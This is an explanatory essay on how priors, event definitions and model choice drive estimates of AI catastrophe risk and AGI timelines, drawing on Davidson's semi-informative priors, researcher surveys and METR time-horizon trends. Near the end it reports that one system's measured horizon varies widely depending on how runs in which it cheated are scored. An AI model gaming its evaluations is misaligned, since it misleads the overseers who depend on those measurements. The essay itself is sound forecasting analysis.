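# Priors and Model Choice in Probability Estimates for AI Progress and AI Risk

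## What a probability of AI catastrophe is built from

A probability of AI catastrophe, informally called P(doom), measures how strongly someone expects artificial intelligence to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, usually by a fixed date. Forecasters, AI researchers and policy analysts give these probabilities, as well as probabilities for dates, such as the chance that a system able to do most human work exists by 2040. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can get these figures by counting past cases. An estimator has to start from an initial probability, choose a description of how the relevant part of the world works, and then adjust for evidence. Bayesian theory, the best-known theory of that adjustment, specifies exactly how to adjust but leaves much of the choice of initial probability and description to the estimator.

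People who have thought hard about the probability of AI catastrophe still disagree widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a structured debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 between sceptics of AI risk and people concerned about it. At the outset, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts from this 250-fold difference. After eight weeks of debate, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, which still differ by a factor of about 170.

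The study's figures cover both extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100, in which, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below one million. Lohn at one point shortens this to extinction, which is a narrower event and so cannot be more probable.

Some of the spread comes from the two groups' different starting points. The sceptics, most of them generalist forecasters, started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid end of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants, all of them specialists, started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, as when humans reached most continents and the large mammals there died out. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the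 concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. So the groups differed in their starting points and in what they would accept as evidence, which Bayes' theorem treats separately.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, or credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core rules. The first is that credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any statement must equal the total credence in the possibilities where it is true. The second is that when new evidence arrives, the believer must set the credence in every possibility it rules out to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

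Bayes' theorem follows from these rules and the usual definition of conditional probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. Write the line once for each of two rival hypotheses, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂))

The left side is the posterior odds. A posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after updating on the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, where a prior is the probability before taking that evidence into account. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

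Suppose a sceptic and a concerned forecaster start from the opening medians of the 2023 study, and a safety test then gives an alarming result. Both think this result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptic's prior odds are 1 to 999, so her posterior odds are 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. The concerned forecaster's prior odds are 1 to 3, so his posterior odds are 10 to 3, or about 77%. Both have updated correctly, and his odds are still 333 times hers because both multiplied their odds by ten.

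A probability is a prior only relative to evidence that has not yet been taken into account. The 0.1% and the 25% were posteriors with respect to everything the participants had read and lived through by 2023, and they become priors when the next result comes in. Priors in AI risk are therefore hard to inspect, because each reflects a good deal of undocumented updating.

### The models behind the likelihoods

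To say how probable a given test result is, an estimator needs a model, a description definite enough to assign a probability to each possible observation. A hypothesis such as "AI causes a catastrophe by 2100" is not definite enough on its own. The model class is the set of hypotheses or models that the analysis allows to be true. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) treats the prior as part of the model too. It says that in practice the mathematical forms come from subject knowledge and scientific conjecture, but also from convenience, the habits of a discipline and what a computer can handle.

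An estimator can be unsure about a model in two ways. One is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the value of a quantity inside the model. Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of one hour, meaning it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Suppose also that the horizon of successive systems doubles at a steady pace. After 28 months, the horizon is 128 hours if a doubling takes four months, but 16 hours if it takes seven. Further measurements of the trend will narrow this eightfold gap.

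Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which model, if any, has the right structure. In the example, it concerns whether the steady doubling continues. Growth could instead follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve that starts at the same four-month doubling pace and levels off at 1,000 hours. After one year, steady doubling gives 8 hours and the S-shaped curve gives 7.9, a difference too small to measure in practice. After four years, they give 4,096 hours and about 800. An analyst who fits only the doubling model to the first year's data can estimate the doubling time very precisely and report a narrow interval for year four that is wrong by a factor of five if growth follows the S-shaped curve.

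Neither of these is random in the way a dice throw is. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when someone has seen only three of its faces. The roll is random, but the marks on the other three faces are unknown, and the theory of dice rolls doesn't help determine them. He argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is like the uncertainty about the hidden faces, so analysts should state the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately instead of combining it into one probability.

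### When the right model is missing

Misspecification is the situation in which no member of the model class describes the process that produces the data. The formula for the posterior probability of a model shows why it is easy to miss. With models M₁, M₂ and so on, and data y,

P(Mₖ|y) = P(Mₖ) × P(y|Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) × P(y|Mⱼ)

Here P(y|Mₖ) is the probability of the data under model k, averaged over the model's parameter values and weighted by their prior. The sum in the denominator includes only the models on the list, so their posterior probabilities add up to 1 however bad the list is.

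A coin example shows the consequence. An analyst considers two models, a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. The real coin lands heads 70% of the time. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the data fit both models poorly, but the likelihood ratio favors the fair coin by about 1,260 to 1. The analyst is now 99.9% sure that the coin is fair, even though a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in only about one of every 25,000 runs of 100 tosses. The posterior alone doesn't reveal this poor fit, but checking whether a fair coin would plausibly produce the data does.

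Gelman and Shalizi insist on asking that question, and they give an example from their own work. They were estimating how rich, middle-income and poor Americans vote in each state. Their first model let states differ in their overall lean towards the Republicans but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. They built a larger model in which the effect of income varied by state, and found that the gap between how rich and poor people vote is much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to add ethnic groups, but the larger model failed too, and they had to allow for curves that bend. They never computed the probability that any of these models was true. They used Bayesian calculation to fit each model, but they discovered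 that a model needed replacing by comparing it with the data, which is not part of that calculation.

Survey researchers can check a curve against thousands of answers. The output of a model of how advanced AI leads to catastrophe can't be checked this way because no such catastrophe has happened, though the model's intermediate steps may be checkable. The method that fixed the voting study is therefore weakest for the final probability, P(doom), where it is most needed.

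### Coherent, calibrated, correct

An estimate can go wrong in more than one way, and people often mistake one virtue of an estimate for another. Coherence concerns how a person's credences fit together at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates incoherence with someone who gives a statement a credence of 0.75 and its negation 0.30. If she bets at matching prices, she pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $5 whatever happens. This incoherence can be detected from her credences alone, without any knowledge of the world.

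Calibration does require such knowledge. A forecaster is calibrated if about one in ten of the events she gives 10% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening is coherent, but she is badly calibrated if only fifty of them happen. Frequentist statisticians have long made roughly this point to Bayesians, urging them to care about how reliable their methods are as well as how coherent their opinions are.

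A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. About a tenth of the events to which well-calibrated forecasters assign 10% will happen, so one such event does not refute them. The question about 2100 will be resolved only once. Suppose the century ends without a catastrophe. The sceptics' initial median probability for that outcome was 99.9% and the concerned group's was 75%, so the likelihood ratio would favour the sceptics' forecast by only 1.33, even though the two estimates of the risk, 0.1% and 25%, differ by a factor of 250.

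### The critique and who accepts it

The critique of probability estimates for AI catastrophe is that the prior and the model class are both inputs, and that updating only redistributes probability within that class.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the role of the prior with a birdwatcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The two core rules don't settle whether she should become more confident that the next raven will be black. Her confidence rises under some coherent priors and stays the same or even falls under others. Anyone who finds it absurd for her confidence to fall is appealing to something beyond coherence.

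Einstein's work on Mercury is a well-known illustration of the claim about updating. In 1915 he worked out that his new theory of general relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had received no new astronomical data. A rule that changes credences only when new evidence arrives has trouble accounting for this, because the gain came from a new theory and a derivation connecting it to old facts, and the rule doesn't provide a way to produce either one.

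Committed Bayesians can accept all three claims, and many do. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be unbiased, which roughly means spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This requirement has long been controversial. Gelman and Shalizi use Bayesian methods but object to the philosophy that usually comes with them. In that philosophy, an idealised Bayesian is certain that one of the listed hypotheses is the exact and complete truth. Gelman and Shalizi point out that working scientists are not certain of this. They also report meeting Bayesian statisticians who saw no point in checking a model's fit because they considered models subjective anyway.

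How much this matters for AI is still disputed. Optimists about evidence can argue that rival accounts of AI risk depend on different interpretations of the many available facts about algorithms, economies and governments, and that enough such evidence will outweigh almost any prior. Pessimists reply that the rival accounts agree about nearly everything observable before the catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evidence barely changes either side's estimate. Both arguments are reasonable, but which one applies depends on whether the evidence available in time is more probable under one account than under another. The answer may differ between a forecast of next year's AI capabilities and a forecast of extinction.

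Someone making or judging such an estimate faces these problems in a fairly natural order. She defines the event and sets a prior for it, often using how frequently similar events occurred in a set of past cases, called a reference class. She then chooses the model's structure and updates on evidence that helps distinguish between the candidate models. She checks her forecasts against outcomes where they exist, and can at least compare her numbers with other people's where they don't. She sets aside some probability for the case in which every model she considered is wrong, and decides whether to report one number or a range. Finally, she works out whether a different prior or model would have changed what she, or the people she advises, should do.

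## Defining the event and setting the prior

Before setting a prior, an estimator has to define the event, and people use P(doom) for several. Extinction means that no human survives. Researchers in the field usually define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which includes extinction but also a future in which people live on under AI systems they can never remove. "Catastrophe" on its own often means a death toll. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

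Extinction counts both as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. A permanent loss of control with few deaths counts only as the first, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity but lets the survivors rebuild counts only as the second. Suppose someone gives 1% to extinction, 4% to permanent loss of control with few deaths, and 6% to mass death followed by recovery. Her probability is then 1% for extinction, 5% for an existential catastrophe and 7% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and she could call any of these her P(doom).

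"Existential catastrophe" can also carry a value judgement. The discussion around *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* includes a reply to the risk researcher Seth Baum, whose critics worry that the term can be defined in both normative and non-normative ways. Two forecasters may expect the same future, such as one where people live comfortably but have no influence over how the world is run, and still disagree about whether humanity has lost its potential.

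Deadlines also differ. Rosenberg and colleagues used 2100, while the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used 2050 when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. People can disagree enormously even about a single event with a fixed deadline. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news summary, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low, and some thought nobody knows enough to give a figure.

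An estimate also depends on assumptions about how people will respond to the danger. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if governments do nothing new and at 5% if they regulate AI strictly, and she thinks the two courses are equally likely. Her overall probability is 12.5%. A minister deciding whether to regulate needs the 20% and the 5%, because the 12.5% includes a guess about the minister's own decision.

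A precisely defined event is easier to judge, but it may not be the event people care about. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The fine print defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% for that event, but they think exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

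### Two wordings of full automation

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers about when machines will outperform people at everything, using two wordings of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. In one wording, "high-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, "full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

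In every survey round, the forecast date for full automation of occupations is decades later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task. This seems inconsistent, because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reaches 50% as the forecast date.

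| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years of the first survey. The last row shows the newest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that edition, gives a response rate of 10% and 1,580 respondents in the final analysis.

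Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents answered the question about occupations after several others on particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or considered adoption despite instructions not to.

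The answer format affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence reached 50% in 17 years. The other half received years and supplied the probabilities, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. An analyst who uses the 2047 date as her prior also adopts that equal weighting.

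### Priors from indifference

After defining the event, an estimator can get a prior from a reference class, a principle of indifference or judgement, and most people mix them. Under a principle of indifference, she spreads her credence evenly over the possibilities, as objective Bayesians favour. The weakness of this method is that the result depends on how she lists the possibilities. Even odds between "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" give a 50% chance of catastrophe. If she splits catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, then spreads the probability evenly over the three outcomes, the chance is 67%. Priors that favour simpler hypotheses have a related weakness, since what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses.

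Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from a more careful version of indifference to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Using a rule from the mathematician Laplace, he treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and initially assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). There had been 64 failed years by 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 20%.

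Davidson then rejects this result. Before any research had begun, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. The chance within the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The choice of uninformative prior matters too. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 1, and it lowers the 20% to about 11%.

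In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced Davidson's work, a reader proposes indifference over people instead of years. Someone who asks when AGI will arrive could assume that she is a random member of the group of people who ever ask before it does. If the number of people asking doubles every ten years, half of them ask in the last ten years before AGI, so her median wait is ten years. Neither this assumption nor the one behind Laplace's rule is obviously unreasonable, but Laplace's rule gives a median wait of 71 years after 70 years without AGI.

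### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy keeps the assumption that every year has the same unknown chance of success but replaces the opening 1/2 with a first-trial probability f, the chance that the first year of serious research succeeds. It helps to add imaginary observations to the real ones. Before research begins, imagine 1/f years with exactly one success among them, so for f = 1/300 that is one success in 300 years. After n real years of failure there is still only one success, now in 1/f + n years, so the chance of success in the next year is

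1 / (1/f + n)

To get the chance over several years, multiply together the chances of failing in each. Write N for 1/f. The chance of failing next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance of then failing in the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Each denominator cancels against the next numerator. What remains after m years is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1), and subtracting this from 1 gives

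P(success within m years) = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

If no year counts as a success, there will be 70 failed years by the end of 2026. The probability of success over the following ten years is then 10/81 (about 12%) with f = 1/2, 10/379 (about 2.6%) with f = 1/300, and 10/1079 (about 0.9%) with f = 1/1000. Whether any year counts as a success depends on how the event is defined. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model Astra may mark the start of the AGI era.

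Failure to build AGI lowers an optimist's estimate far more than a pessimist's. Seventy years of failure cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72 for the optimist, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 for the pessimist. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. On his account, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 must come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

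The estimate therefore depends mostly on f, which Davidson sets using four reference classes. The one he finds most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 scientific and technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his conservative estimate from this class is 1/300, which means a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, which means a 50% chance within 50 years. He also argues that f should exceed 1/3000.

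The best data are on notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that about one in 170 open problems is solved in a given year. Davidson considers this the least informative class because proving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society are more like AGI, but there have been very few. Assuming there have been two, he derives an upper limit of 1/130 for f. He uses the remaining class to check that f is not too high. If researchers are now trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within ten years, f should be below 1/100.

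This is an example of the reference class problem. The closest comparisons have the poorest data, and somebody has to judge how much weight to give closeness. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and says a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Across his preferred range, the ten-year probability rises from 0.9% to 5.6%.

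The formula has no input for progress short of AGI. In 2020, setting f = 1/300 gave a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by the end of 2036. Six more years without AGI lower that probability to 2.6%, however much AI systems improved during those years. Davidson lists this among the framework's weaknesses and intends the result as a starting point, to be updated on other evidence such as the growth trends that other models use.

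### What counts as a trial

Davidson measures effort by time, then by researchers' work, and then by computation. His estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, made with data up to 2020, rises with each change.

| Trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, count starts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

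A research trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Davidson chooses f for these trials so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same probability as it would with calendar-year trials. AI research grew at about 11% a year by his preferred measure, which counts peer-reviewed papers. At that pace, 1% increases come about 2.5 times as often, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 typical ones. In the formula above, the 64 failed years become 159 and the 16 years to come become 40. With f = 1/300, the probability is 40/498, or 8%, about double the calendar-year figure. The extra past failures lower the probability a little, but the extra future trials raise it by more.

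For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The price of computation was falling and spending on it was rising, so many such trials would occur before 2036, with the exact number depending on a forecast of spending. In one version of the calculation with the central f, Davidson gets 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. The 15% in the table is higher mostly because he gives half the weight to a recent starting date, on the view that attempts were very unlikely to succeed before computers approached the power of a brain.

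His overall estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. It combines the three kinds of trial and assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. Other inputs he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the report from the research group Epoch AI, dismisses the whole approach as useless because AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone a sensible probability for one. Davidson's defence is that nobody has to believe in the trials literally. Each choice of inputs amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will need, and one can judge that distribution directly. He also built models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades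 they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. These points help answer the objection that the trials are fictional, but they do not make f any easier to estimate.

### Priors from judgement

Davidson's choice of classes and weights already depends on judgement. The more direct method is to ask people for the probability, and then the result depends on whom one asks and how one combines the answers. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 answers, the median was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the 2024 round. The median and the mean are both fair summaries of the same answers, but between rounds the median doubled while the mean rose by only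 2.1 percentage points.

The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from the audience, who had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk. The organisers had also added a qualification to the wording and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and two years had passed. Surveys of researchers have selection problems too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that they may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

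Estimates still differ widely after careful deliberation. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

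### The case against any prior for extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor cite that tournament to argue that no available method can justify a probability of human extinction from AI for use in public policy. They hold that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject. A forecaster can justify a probability by induction from past cases or by deduction from a theory. Without either, she can only ask people to trust her subjective judgement.

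Induction works to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. It works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car insurance, where a different choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%. It is less reliable in geopolitics. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or will lose control of it.

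Deduction requires a reliable theory, which astronomers have for asteroid impacts. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some analysts assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less reliable, and it doesn't bear on loss of control.

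That leaves subjective judgement, which in their view only lets the forecaster give a number without explaining it. She still needs past cases or a theory to support the number, and the written rationales from the tournament were mostly speculation. They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show skill at this one.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones. Their argument therefore weakens a prior for extinction much more than it weakens Davidson's prior for AGI, which rests on a history of research efforts. To turn a prior for AGI into one for extinction, an estimator has to multiply it by the chance that AGI leads to extinction, which no history of research efforts helps to estimate.

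In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) replies with a defence of numerical estimates. She worked for Metaculus when she wrote it and had earlier worked on the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that those who avoid numbers use words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also let people say in advance what would change their minds. In her example, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%, and an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their risk estimate to one in a thousand, while the second, who had given it an 80% chance, barely changes theirs.

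The first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, already ten times the total risk he started with. He could coherently raise his estimate to one in 10,000 at most. But this mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if he had gone from "negligible" to "worrying".

Hickman's evidence that forecasts work without a clear reference class is weaker. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% by February 11, while newspapers still disagreed. Russia invaded on February 24. This was one case, and the forecasters could draw on earlier wars and daily news of troop movements. For AI extinction, Hickman values identifying the events that would come first more than the exact distribution of people's P(doom), and the Ukraine example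 fits that purpose better.

A reader commenting on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it may be higher than people think as well as lower. The reader asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can then be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they argue that advocates of restrictions carry the burden of proof because they rely on high estimates. That is a defensible rule about when a state may coerce people, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast. We can sometimes know that a measure changes a risk without knowing how large the risk is. For example, we can know that seat belts save lives without knowing the accident rate. But we still need a theory or past cases to make that judgment, and Narayanan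 and Kapoor argue that we have neither for AI extinction.

### What to write down

Their argument does show that a sceptic can reasonably reject any single prior for extinction. An estimator can respond by making her prior easy to scrutinise. She should state the event, including its deadline and what she assumes about the response, and list every reference class she considered, including those she rejected, with the result under each.

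In such a record for Davidson's AGI, the event could be AGI, as he defines it, by the end of 2036. Each calendar year starting in 1956 would be a trial, and every year through 2026 would count as a failure. The probabilities follow from the formula above.

| Basis for the prior | f | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 12% |
| Goals of scientific fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% |
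| Goals of scientific fields, conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Goals of scientific fields, lower limit | above 1/3000 | above 0.3% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Transformative technologies | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Technologies that fields are pursuing now | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |

A reader who thinks conjectures are irrelevant can ignore that row, and one who prefers to count researchers' work can redo the column. A record for extinction by 2100 would have more gaps. It might list the species that humans displaced and earlier technologies from search engines to nuclear weapons, which Hickman mentions as rival comparisons. Where a class doesn't yield a number, the estimator should leave the cell empty and give the reason. Readers can then see from the record if the final figure comes mostly from her own judgement.

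## Choosing the structure of the model

Davidson's formula doesn't account for how much AI systems have improved. To use that progress as evidence, a forecaster needs a model that connects what she can measure today to the event she wants to predict. She might extend a trend, simulate the research that produces better systems, estimate how much computation the event requires, or multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Each approach requires choices about structure that the data don't determine, and these choices often affect the estimate more than the data do.

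### Extending a trend

The trend that forecasters extend most often comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR gives AI systems software tasks that skilled people have also been timed on, and estimates each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision of the measurements, estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. METR's estimate of how long the best systems' horizon takes to double depended on the starting year.

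Suppose an analyst wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 31 times 320 minutes, or almost exactly five doublings.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |

The dates span 17 months, although they come from the same measurements and the same exponential curve. They differ only because the analyst has to decide how far back the current trend goes, and to justify that decision she needs a view about what causes the trend. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the fast recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computation. An analyst who agrees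 will treat the years since 2024 as a temporary boost and prefer a longer series, while one who thinks the new training methods changed the pace for good will discard the older data.

Corrections to the measurements matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the statistical fit lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the starting horizon by 20%, from 320 minutes to 256, delays the forecast date for a 167-hour horizon by 29 days at the fastest pace and 63 days at the slowest. The choice of tasks has a somewhat larger effect. On METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, which delays the forecast date by about 100 days.

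In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had tested in March, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The three trends, extended from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, would have reached about 14, 10 and 8 hours by the end of March, so the new result best fits the fastest trend. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone extended to 2.3 times the central estimate, or about 12 hours, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest.

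METR's June 2026 results give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored runs in which the system cheated. The strictest scoring puts GPT-5.6 Sol behind Claude Mythos Preview, while the most lenient gives it a horizon well past 167 hours, which the fastest trend in the table doesn't reach until February 2027. METR does not consider these figures robust, but an analyst who wants to extend the trend from the newest system has to pick one of them or leave the system out.

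### What the time horizon measures

A time horizon is itself the output of a statistical model. For each AI system, METR's original method fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people t minutes. A higher α means a more capable system, and β measures how quickly its success rate drops as tasks get longer. The success rate is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount.

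Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of the straight line. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

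To compare the two versions, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the results for the fifth they had set aside. The flexible curve had the better average score on all 12 accuracy measures. It moved some systems' horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, mainly for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Those intervals cover uncertainty about α and β, but not about the shape of the equation.

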